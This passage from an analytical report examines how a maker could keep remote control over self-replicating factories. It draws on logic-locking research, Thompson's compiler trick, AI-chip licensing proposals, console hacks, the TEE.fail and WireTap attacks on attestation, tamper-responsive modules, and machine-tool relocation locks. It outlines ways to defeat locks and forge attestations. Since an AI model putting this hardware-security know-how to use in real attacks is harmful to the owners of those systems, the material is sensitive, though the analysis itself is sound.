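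These locks also left traces in the arrangement of the gates. Sirone and Subramanyan (2018), in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*, defeated the locks on 65 of 80 circuits protected by one of the new methods. By late 2025, attacks that need no working chip had become the dominant kind, according to *Revisiting Logic Encryption* by Karn, Mankali and colleagues. One such attack predicted the hidden connections in some locks with up to 100 percent accuracy. Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the pattern of gates itself. Their design did better than earlier ones in their tests, which covered only attackers without a working chip.

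Newer schemes have continued to fail. In *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) examined a lock published in 2025 that was supposed to gain strength from extra, encoded inputs. They recovered the hidden encoding from the circuit in every case they tested, including a small commercial processor design. Recovering the encoding removed the lock's claimed advantage, but it is not the same as recovering the key. They also suggested a repair that withstood the attacks they tried.

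A lock built on a strong cipher fails if an attacker can cut the cipher out of the circuit. Aksoy and colleagues describe an earlier lock built around AES, a standard cipher, and show how to recover the original design without breaking the cipher. Their own version hides the connections between the cipher and the circuit. It resisted the attacks they tested, but they call the field a "cat-and-mouse game".

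In October 2026 Tambe, Lodge and colleagues published *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, a study of a lock that changes at every tick of the chip's clock. They consider it effective against an attacker who sees only the chip's inputs and outputs. An attacker with the full circuit diagram could bypass the original version by connecting to the wires just before the lock, so the researchers spread the locking gates through the circuit. In the largest test circuit, an attacker who didn't know where the gates were would face more than 10⁴⁵ possible placements. One who did know could still undo the lock with extra work, so Tambe and colleagues claim to have made attacks harder, not impossible.

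Few of these locks have had much independent testing. *LockForge* (2025) notes that most published schemes come without a reference implementation, and presents a system that uses language models to turn papers on these schemes into working code. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes similar systems that also run SAT attacks and revise the lock. Such tools should help both designers and rivals find weak locks sooner.

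### When the holder owns the factory

Logic locking assumes that the designer programs the key after the foundry has finished the chip. Soon after EPIC appeared, Koontz (2008), commenting in *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, objected that EPIC seemed to assume a pirate with no access to the design tools, the factory or the place where chips receive their keys. Someone with a replicator that makes its own chips would have access to the factory. *TAAL* (2019) argues that a manufacturer can defeat any key-based lock by adding a hidden circuit that leaks the key once the chip is unlocked.

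A maker that wants activation to work should therefore sell units that can't make chips. Otherwise, the holder could alter the locked chip during manufacture.

Academic attacks are also an imperfect guide to how long a rival would need. Researchers usually start with a complete circuit diagram and work on small standard circuits, whereas a rival might have to extract the diagram from a chip layer by layer. On the other hand, a rival only needs the new machine to run, so it doesn't have to reproduce the locked design as a chip pirate does. A rival that can buy ordinary controllers and write software for them can leave the locked chip out.

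### A dependency that copies itself

A rival might respond by checking the plans for new controllers line by line, then building them in the captured factory. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a trick that could defeat such a check. His lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* concerns compilers, which translate the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. A compiler is usually translated by an earlier version of itself.

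Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his. When it translated a new compiler, it added both alterations to the result. He could then delete them from the source code, so that anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Translating that source with the altered compiler would still produce another altered compiler, and so on through every later version. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

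A replicator's control software could do the same. Whenever the factory built a controller, the software would add a requirement for the maker's permission, along with instructions for adding that requirement to the next controller. In von Neumann's terms, the builder would add something that wasn't in the plan. Even if the holder read the whole plan, corrected it and built a new machine, that machine would have the same dependency. The dependency would need no supply line or broadcast until the maker decided to use it.

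The trick depends on the software detecting when it is building a controller. Thompson's compiler matched particular patterns in the source code, and a thorough redesign might remove them. The holder might also notice that a machine built from the clean plans requires permission. A maker could delay the requirement for several generations, but would then have no control over the first ones.

### Wheeler's check

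David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a way to detect Thompson's trick using a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose a company has a suspect compiler, which is supposed to have translated its own source code, and that source code is available. The check has three steps:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler is supposed to, although its machine code will differ because another compiler produced it.
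2. Use this result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the new machine code with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two should be identical. If they differ, either the compiler contains something that isn't in its source or some part of the process doesn't give the same result every time. The independent compiler can be slow, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler published the method in 2005. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, he used it on GCC, a widely used compiler, and detected the trick in another, deliberately corrupted compiler.

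A match in Wheeler's check shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but a dependency written openly in the source would still pass. The rival would have to read the code to find it. The maker may never have supplied the source, and the check can't be run without it.

Hardware is harder to compare than software because two chips made from the same plan always differ slightly, while two programs can match bit for bit. The metering scheme relies on those differences. A rival that suspected the factory's chip-making equipment of adding circuits would need a trusted chip from elsewhere and a way to tell an added circuit from ordinary variation.

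## Hardware roots of trust in a machine that makes machines

Activation works only if something in the new machine keeps it from running without the maker's permission. Software alone is weak protection because whoever holds the machine can rewrite it. Engineers who design phones, game consoles and servers start from a hardware root of trust, a chip or circuit that holds a secret key and carries out the first checks. Unlike phones, however, some replicators might be able to make their own chips.

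### From a secret key to a licence

The checks depend on digital signatures, which use a pair of related numbers called a private key and a public key. Signing requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check a signature. A maker would keep its own private key on its premises and put only the public key in its machines. A holder who took a machine apart would then find no key that could sign new permissions.

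Suppose the controller of a lunar factory contains a root of trust. It would work as follows:

1. During manufacture, the chip generates a private key of its own, which no outside command can read. The manufacturer records the matching public key. The chip also contains the maker's public key and a short start-up program, and nobody can change either of them later.
2. When the power comes on, the start-up program checks the maker's signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that moves the factory's arms. Many chips also store the lowest version number they will accept, so that a holder can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw.
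3. The maker can ask for an attestation, a signed report of what is running. It sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of its software. The maker compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The random number proves that the report is new and not a recording.
4. The maker signs a licence that names the chip and sets a limit, such as a date or a number of copies. The chip runs the replication software only within that limit. A date requires a clock that the holder can't turn back, and a number of copies requires a counter that the holder can't reset.

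Much of this is already ordinary technology. Apple's Secure Enclave, for example, lets only legitimate system software run on iPhones and MacBooks (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2024). Nvidia offers attestation for its two newest generations of data-centre AI chips. A program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from each chip, and an Nvidia service compares them with reference values, daily or on demand.

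The licence has to expire. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable remote off switch, because a device's owner controls which signals reach it and can block an order to stop. If the licence expires, the maker can shut the device down just by not sending a renewal.

The length of the licence is a compromise. On a three-year licence, a factory that copies itself in a year could build three more copies after the maker cut off its owner. A three-month licence would run out before the first copy was finished, but it would also stop the factory of an honest customer whose radio failed for a season. Petrie and colleagues suggest a set of basic functions that work whatever happens to the licence. For a lunar factory, these might include making oxygen but not controllers. They warn that such a set is hard to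 update, so a loophole in it might be permanent.

### Who puts the key into the daughter machine?

A phone gets its key in a factory that the phone company controls or supervises, but a replicator is itself the factory for its copies, and after the sale it belongs to the holder.

The maker could supply the secure chips as vitamins, building them and installing their keys on Earth, then shipping one for each new machine. The maker could then identify each chip by its public key and count the chips.

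If the parent machine makes the chip, the chip has to get its key on site. The parent could copy its own key, but then the maker couldn't tell its descendants apart. A licence for one would work in any of them, and a rival that extracted the key from one machine would have it for them all.

The new chip could instead generate a key and radio the public half to the maker for approval. But the maker could not tell whether the private half was locked inside a properly made chip or stored on a rival's laptop. An attestation from the parent that it had followed the approved plan would not be enough, because it would cover only the software in the parent's controller, and the holder could have altered the tools, the materials or the finished chip.

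Petrie and colleagues face the same problem with AI chips. They want everyone who relies on the secure parts to be satisfied with how the supply chain for those parts is monitored. If a replicator makes its own chips, the replicator's holder owns that supply chain.

### Why the lock has to be a vitamin

The maker's lock is in the factory's controller, which won't run without a licence. If a captured factory can make all its own parts, including controllers, a rival who can direct it can have it make a controller without the licence check and fit that controller to the next machine. That machine can then make more machines without the lock. The lock therefore works only if the factory can't make the secure chip, or can't make something else that the rival can't separate from the chip.

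The maker could rely on each locked factory's controller to reject any plan for an unlocked one, but this works only until the rival breaks or replaces one controller. If that takes four years and the number of unlocked factories then doubles every year, the rival will have 64 of them six years later.

If the chip is a vitamin, meaning a part the machine can't make for itself, a rival who breaks the lock on one controller gains the use of one machine but no new chips. The rival can keep copying the machine only until its stock of chips runs out.

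States could escape the AI-chip scheme in the same way. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the controls. A maker that sold replicators with chip plants inside would give every customer that option.

A maker whose chips are already vitamins still benefits from the lock, because without it the maker would have to guard every box of spares. In the earlier example, a rival captured a unit with enough vitamins for fifteen copies. If the spare controllers need licences, the rival can't use those fifteen sets until it defeats the check. The same applies to chips the rival steals from a shipment or buys from another customer.

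### Encrypting the plans to the chip

The maker could also encrypt the factory's plans so that only the secure chip can read them. A rival that removed the chip would still have the machine but couldn't read its plans. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for AI models. A developer would encrypt a model for particular approved devices, so that the buyer could use the model but not copy it.

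Encryption makes the chip harder to remove, but the daughter machine also needs the plans. The parent has to encrypt a copy for the daughter's chip, and it needs a rule for which chips qualify. If any chip qualifies, the rival can submit its own key and read the plans. If the chip needs a certificate from the maker, the maker's only good reason to trust the chip is having built it, so the lock again depends on a vitamin.

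The comparison with AI models also makes the replicator look more secure than it is. A factory's parts and motor commands reveal much of its plans, while a model's answers don't directly reveal the billions of numbers inside it. A customer planning to break with the maker could keep its licence long enough to watch the factory build one complete copy.

Encryption would still hide how the software corrects for worn tools and other changes during a build.

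### Fitting another controller

A rival that can replace the secure chip with another controller and write new software doesn't have to break the chip. Petrie and colleagues, discussing military drones, call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody could swap out the secure chip during a conflict.

People already replace controllers in ordinary machines, whose expensive mechanical parts respond to whatever controller is connected to them. Machine shops keep old milling machines in use by connecting them to a PC running LinuxCNC, a free program descended from one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed in the 1990s. Car enthusiasts have built engine computers from kits such as MegaSquirt since the early 2000s.

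These are easy cases. A milling machine has a few motors and a person standing next to it, and an engine computer mainly has to time fuel and sparks. A replicator's controller would have to run a refinery, a machine shop and an assembly line. Several things would affect how hard the swap was:

- **Another source of controllers.** A rival with access to Earth's markets can buy industrial computers. A rival cut off on the Moon faces the whole chip problem again.
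- **The connections.** An ordinary motor turns when current flows through its windings. The maker could give each motor and sensor a small chip that accepts only signed commands, but the rival could cut that chip out and drive the windings directly. Sensors would be harder, since their calibration data might be stored in the chip.
- **The number of units.** A rival with one captured factory risks wrecking it with a bad program. A rival with several can experiment.
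- **The control software.** The new controller needs programs for every process that the old one ran.

Writing software for a factory's production processes could take far more work than learning to operate its motors and sensors. Suppose the factory has 40 kinds of motor and sensor, each taking one engineer a month to learn to operate, and 300 production processes, each taking an engineer six months to program and test. The total is 1,840 months of work, or about three years for a team of fifty. If the maker made the connections to the motors and sensors twice as hard to work out, the team would need less than one extra month, whereas making the processes twice as hard to program would add three years.

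In this example, the difficulty of breaking the secure chip doesn't affect the replacement time, because the rival throws the chip away. The chip delays the rival mainly by keeping the old software unreadable, so a rival that stole a readable copy from the maker's offices would avoid most of the work.

Some designers of AI chips propose putting the guard and the processor on one chip, which stops a rival from removing the guard and keeping the processor. This helps only if the rival wants the processor. A smuggler of AI chips does, because the processor makes the chip valuable. Someone who captures a lunar factory wants the furnaces, mills and arms, and may accept a much worse processor.

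### Proposals for AI chips

The most active work on locks of this kind concerns AI chips, because the United States restricts their sale to China and smugglers evade the restrictions. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank CNAS, suggested adding an operating licence to exported chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. The same month, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND, proposed a similar "offline licensing" scheme. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* presented a minimal design that some existing chips could perhaps support within a year.

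CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert adversary avoids tampering that might be noticed, while an open one doesn't care whether it is noticed. A rival that has already broken with the maker is an open adversary.

Petrie and colleagues' more ambitious 2025 design would place a "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it could see all the data going in and out. The processor might block the chip unless the owner installed an update every few months. The power to change its rules could belong to the owner, to one government, or to a group of governments that all had to sign any change. A state buying a replicator might accept a dependency more readily if its signature were required, although it could then veto changes that the maker wanted.

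*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to add such a guard. Building it into the chip gives the best security. A separate guard could be added to existing hardware sooner, but an attacker could detach it more easily. A firmware update would be quicker still, but it relies on whatever protection the chip already has, and physical attacks can make some chips accept unsigned firmware.

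New chips with built-in guards would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unguarded ones in advanced AI development. This includes one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to fall too far behind to matter. A maker of replicators couldn't count on obsolescence in the same way, because an old unlocked replicator can make more unlocked replicators, so the lock would have to be in the first unit sold.

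### Law and location checks in late 2026

Governments and vendors have adopted much less than these proposals describe. The main US bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with finding smuggled chips, not switching them off. Lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

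*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as it stood in June, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether anyone had diverted them, within a year of enactment. On-site inspections, regular declarations by a trusted company or an electronic location check would all count. The text is not to be read as requiring a "kill switch", a mechanism that stops a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also directs officials to estimate the cost of defeating stronger mechanisms on a large scale, which a maker of replicators would also want to know.

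Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the first deadline was 180 days in the original bill, and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries instead that the required mechanisms could create new security weaknesses.

An electronic location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. Petrie and colleagues expect that such checks will usually identify only the country a chip is in. On the Moon, the signals would travel by radio at the speed of light, so an answer within one millisecond would place a chip less than 150 kilometres from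 the maker's beacon.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out its AI chips to install its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also inspect customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*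 notes that the company had announced no penalties for refusing.

Nvidia describes the tool's program as read-only, so it can report on a chip but can't disable it. Even so, The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its products, which the company denies. A replicator customer would be asked to accept far more than a location check.

A location check can find a registered chip that has moved, but it would miss daughter machines with controllers built by a rival, which matter most to the maker. Those machines have no registered key and do not respond to the check.

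### How long game consoles held out

Game consoles provide a long public record of how well locks hold up against people who own the locked machine. Console companies want the machine to run only software they have signed, but some owners want to run their own programs or pirated games. The table gives the time from each console's launch until someone publicly ran unapproved code or defeated a main protection.

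| Console | Launch | First public defeat | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Andrew Huang extracts the secret start-up code, 2002 | About half a year |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Hackers demonstrate unapproved code, December 2006 | About 1 year |
| Wii | November 2006 | Hackers demonstrate unapproved code, December 2007 | About 1 year |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | George Hotz gets past the main software protection, January 2010 | About 3 years |
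| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Researchers publish a flaw in the permanent start-up code, April 2018 | About 1 year |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Markus Gaasedelen defeats the start-up checks on the original model, early 2026 | About 12 years |

The Xbox One's figure depends on what counts as a defeat. In 2024, more than ten years after the console's launch, another researcher released a way to take control of the part of the system that runs apps, but it didn't unlock the games or the deeper protections.

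Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner might attack it. Tony Chen, one of its engineers, said in a 2019 talk that the design trusted only the main processor chip and treated everything else, including the memory and the disk, as open to tampering. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a restricted developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the rest of the system, so the twelve years may partly reflect a lack of interest.

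Two of the shorter-lived locks failed in ways that would worry a maker. In December 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that a mistake in Sony's signatures allowed outsiders to calculate a private signing key for the PlayStation 3. Anyone with that key could approve software for every console, and a maker that lost its signing key would lose control of all its machines at once. Nintendo couldn't repair the Switch's flawed start-up code in consoles it had already sold, because the code was permanent, so it could only correct the chips in new ones.

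These times don't directly show how long a rival would take to replace the controller. Console hackers are hobbyists with little money, whereas a state could pay for a laboratory and a large staff. But hackers can buy as many consoles as they like and share their results, while a rival might have only one captured machine. Hackers also have to defeat the console's own chip, because the games run on it, but a rival could fit another controller instead.

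### Cheap attacks on server attestation

In 2025, three academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment connected to its memory to defeat protections that Intel and AMD sell to cloud customers, including attestation.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Result | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Brief physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected data on Intel systems; defeated attestation on AMD systems | Intel and AMD: physical attacks of this kind are outside what the products protect against |
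| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software; DDR4 memory | Extracted an Intel attestation key, which allows forged reports | Intel: outside the product's scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the server's software; newer DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secrets from AMD systems | Intel and AMD: outside scope; AMD planned no fix |

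The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix, also used the keys it had stolen against Nvidia's attestation, and could make AI work appear to run on a protected Nvidia chip when it didn't. According to Intel's documentation, trust in a protected graphics chip relies on the protected main processor beside it, so one company's key matters to another's product.

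A rival who forged attestations could send the maker regular reports that a factory was running approved software while the factory built something else. The maker might keep renewing the licence, and would lose the early warning that attestation was supposed to provide.

The vendors' replies are reasonable for a cloud company, which keeps its servers in guarded buildings. But a replicator's holder normally has unsupervised physical access to the machine for years. A replicator maker that used an ordinary server chip as its root of trust would be relying on protection that the chip's manufacturer doesn't claim to offer.

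## Disabling a machine that is opened, moved or stolen

Server chips rely on guarded buildings for physical security. The maker of a replicator could instead seal the controller in a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases keys or disables the machine when it detects opening, probing or unauthorised movement. The maker could also build in a remote shutdown. With either method, someone who captures the machine still keeps part of it.

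| Mechanism | What the maker gains | What the captor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks | An inspector can see that someone opened the machine | A working machine and everything stored in it |
| Key erasure | The controller's secrets, including encrypted plans, stay secret | All the machinery, without its software |
| Physical disablement | The damaged component never works again | The other components, and the broken one to study |
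| Shutdown on command or on loss of contact | Production stops, and the maker can restart it | An intact machine, with its secrets still inside |

A seal helps only if someone inspects it and can tell an untouched seal from a carefully repaired one. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested hundreds of kinds of seal and found that people could defeat most of them within minutes using simple tools.

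A permanently disabled machine is still worth capturing, because a rival can measure its gears, analyse its alloys and connect its furnaces and mills to new controllers. The maker would have to destroy the whole factory to leave nothing useful, and might do so because of a false alarm and with the customer's staff inside.

A rival with several controllers can also afford to lose some. Suppose an attack on a sealed controller has a 10 percent chance of success and destroys the controller if it fails. The captured unit in the earlier example carries vitamins for fifteen copies, so the rival has 16 controllers. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

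1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81 percent

The real chance would probably be higher, because the engineers would learn from their failures. The maker can give each controller a different key, but if every controller can decrypt the same plans, the engineers need only one success to read them.

### Modules that erase their own keys

Banks keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that use the keys without revealing them. In a typical module with a tamper response, a mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board. A sensor measures the mesh continuously, and drilling through the mesh breaks or connects tracks, which changes the reading. The module stores the keys in memory that needs constant power, so a battery supplies both the memory and the sensor when the module is unplugged. The module erases the keys if the sensor detects an attack, and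 also loses them if the battery runs out.

The US government certifies such modules under the FIPS 140 standard. The first version, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, set four levels of security, and later versions have kept them. The current version was approved in 2019, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. At Level 3, a module must erase its unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover or door. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, Level 4 extends this protection to the entire enclosure, so cutting through a wall must also trigger the erasure. The module must also withstand deliberately induced faults and react to abnormal temperatures or voltages, which an attacker might use to make it malfunction.

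Utimaco, a security company that sells these modules, describes Level 4 as the only level meant for places where nobody can guarantee physical security (*FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*). A Level 4 module is therefore a better starting point for a replicator than an ordinary server chip, but its certificate doesn't include an estimate of how long the enclosure would resist an attack by a national laboratory.

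An enclosure also can't protect secrets that the software reveals. In 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM module without opening it, although its hardware had the top certification under the first version of the standard. They sent IBM's banking software a series of legitimate commands that together revealed enough to work out the keys. A replicator's controller would have to accept far more kinds of command than a bank's module, and each kind could leak secrets.

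### Why nuclear weapons have guards as well as locks

The best-known locks against capture are the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which keep anyone without the right code from arming them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the links for American weapons in NATO countries. Allied forces there operated many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry the weapons, sometimes with only a few American guards nearby. The links were meant to stop an ally, a rogue officer or a thief from using a weapon without the president's permission.

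Governments keep the designs of nuclear weapons' code locks secret. According to public accounts, later locks disable the weapon after a few wrong codes and sit deep inside it, where they are hard to bypass. Some weapons also have a separate function that lets their crew disable them without a nuclear explosion.

These measures leave the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in place, and that material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A state that stole a locked weapon could reuse the material in its own weapon. The United States therefore also guards its weapons, and the locks are meant partly to delay a thief until soldiers recover the weapon.

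After 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine gave up the last warheads in 1996 under a diplomatic agreement, so nobody found out how long the code locks would have held against a country with its own missile industry.

A replicator's maker has the same problem, because the furnaces, mills and arms remain even when a lock works perfectly. The maker would be better off if the tamper response destroyed the part that is hardest to replace, such as a control chip.

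### The restricted nanofactory

The proposal closest to a sealed replicator comes from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder. Their paper *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003) describes a "personal nanofactory" about the size of a microwave oven. Molecular tools fixed inside it would make tiny blocks and join them into larger products, including more nanofactories. The tools would depend on the factory's power supply, so they couldn't work if someone took them out.

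The factory would need permission from a central controller before each job, and it would build only designs with a valid cryptographic signature. In the strictest version, it would need a continuous connection and would permanently disable itself if disconnected. The factory would use this connection to report any attempt to open it as the attempt happened, and Phoenix and Treder expect the police to arrest anyone who tried. The controller could also switch off every factory of a given model if someone found a flaw in that model.

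Phoenix and Treder would let people copy the factory freely, because each copy would have the same restrictions. They want to control what the factories make, especially weapons and unrestricted factories. A maker trying to limit a customer's growth could use the same system to require approval for each new factory.

The two founders acknowledge that the scheme depends on factories being extremely hard to tamper with. Anyone who got one factory to build an unapproved product could make an unrestricted factory and give away copies. They also warn that too many restrictions would create a black market, and that a second, independent project to develop the technology would be much easier than the first.

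They nevertheless conclude that the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", although nobody had built such a factory to test them on. Jacobstein's warning that a determined adversary can get round most embedded controls applies here too. The threat of arrest would do little to stop a state from opening the factory in its own laboratory. The physicist Richard Jones raised a more basic objection to this kind of technology in *Soft Machines* (2004), arguing that rigid machinery so small would have to cope with constant jostling by heat and with surfaces that stick together.

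### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Manufacturers have sold machines with a simpler tamper response for more than twenty years. Computer-controlled machine tools can make parts for missiles and nuclear equipment, so exporters want to know if a buyer moves one. According to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, one supplier began fitting relocation detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and to all its new machines in April 2007. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that the Japanese company Mazak later did the same. After each move, the owner of a Mazak machine needs a new code from the company to restart it.

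TMTS's Taiwanese specification *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024) describes two versions of a system that detects when a machine has been moved. In the hardware version, a sensor with its own backup power records movement even when the machine is off. If the machine moves too far, the controller locks it, and only the manufacturer can unlock it. The software version displays a QR code, which the customer scans with a phone so that a website can check the phone's location. If the customer doesn't enter an unlocking code within seven days, the machine locks. But someone could photograph the QR code and scan the picture at the approved address, so the specification requires a trusted person to visit the machine. DMG Mori's *Export Control* describes a similar visit, in which an employee checks the machine's GPS position against the registered one.

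The Japanese government has encouraged these locks. A 2009 notice from the trade ministry (METI), *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について*, relaxed the rules on moving a machine within the same country if it had a detector and kept the same owner and user. In 2014 the ministry made detectors compulsory for certain machines that exporters sold to be held in stock in some countries. Exporters accepted that the requirement made sales to China and India possible, but objected to it for seven other Asian markets, including Singapore and Thailand (CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015)).

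The exporters make their strongest claim for the locks in *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a letter to the ministry from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC. They argue that a locked machine can't cut metal, so nobody can use it for a forbidden purpose. They also concede that machine tools account for most breaches of buyers' promises not to resell or move equipment without permission. The exporters had an interest in arguing for the locks because they were asking the ministry to treat such breaches more leniently. Their argument also assumes that the buyer can't defeat the lock or fit another controller.

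A relocation lock does not prevent misuse of a machine that stays where it was installed. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (StateWatch, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified nearly 1,400 Western machine tools at more than 160 Russian weapons plants. More than 80 percent had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, when exporting them was often legal. If the machines were still at their registered addresses, a relocation lock would not have disabled them. Similarly, a maker might sell a replicator to a friendly state that later becomes a rival, and the lock would not disable the replicator unless it was moved.

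DMG Mori made more of the identified machines than any other company and once owned a factory in Russia. Its own investigation found that former employees of its Russian businesses had sold 122 units of equipment without management's approval. DMG Mori (2024) denied involvement in illegal exports but couldn't rule out deliveries by third parties, and said it was fitting more relocation devices.

Other machines reached Russia after the invasion through intermediaries. A Japanese investigation in 2025 found that more than 300 Tsugami machine tools were missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. About 30 had turned up in Russia, and nobody could disable them remotely, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies*. The number in Russia may be much higher, since StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) puts Russian imports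 of Tsugami lathes and components at over $62 million in 2024 alone. Russian buyers also bought Western machines that had been used in China for decades (Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production*). Many of these were presumably built before the locks existed.

These figures show that the locks didn't keep Western machine tools out of Russian arms plants. They can't show how many diversions the locks prevented, because they don't separate machines with locks from those without. A lock on one manufacturer's products is of limited use when the buyer can get another's, though buyers of the first replicators might not have that alternative.

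Russian companies are also replacing the controllers. ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* cites documents in which the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey plans to replace the control systems of Western machines it already has. In May 2026 DMG Mori's former factory exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models with a Russian control system. Many Russian manufacturers still preferred Japanese controls, partly because their staff knew how to use them.

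Locks that disable a moved machine can also inconvenience honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a man who owned a Mori Seiki milling machine outright but couldn't move it without getting an unlocking code from the manufacturer. The American manufacturer Haas now lets customers confirm a machine's location with a phone app after its dealer opens a work order. Customers can also get a code that turns off the motion sensor for five days (Haas' *Customer Geolocation* (2025)).

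### Tractors, trains and satellite terminals

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of the machines about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, the thieves then found that they couldn't use the machines, which had been locked remotely. Farm Equipment adds that GPS last placed the machines in the village of Zakhan Yurt.

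CNN's only source for the story was a businessman it didn't name. He said the machines were on a farm near Grozny and that the thieves had apparently found consultants to try to bypass the lock. He added that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts. The case suggests that a remote lock can stop thieves who don't expect one, but it doesn't show how long the lock would have held against the consultants.

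In 2022 several Polish trains made by the Polish company Newag wouldn't start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who examined the control software and got the trains running within months. In December 2023 the researchers publicly reported finding code that disabled trains if they stood still for too long or spent time at certain competitors' workshops. They also reported that replacing a component triggered a lock in some trains. Newag denied putting such code in its trains and sued the researchers.

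If the researchers are right, the locks disabled the trains of customers who had bought them legally and had only chosen another mechanic. A replicator's customer would have reason to fear the same treatment, and so to investigate the controller before any dispute began. The researchers could examine about thirty trains and compare their software, an advantage that a rival might lack.

The largest recent shutdown involved Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Russian troops had smuggled in thousands of terminals, which they used for communication and for controlling drones. SpaceX couldn't switch Starlink off over the battlefield because Ukrainian forces relied on it too, according to The Washington Times (2026). By 31 January 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX had begun blocking terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to stop their use on drones. On 2 February Ukraine's defence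 minister announced a list of approved terminals, according to The Insider. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February.

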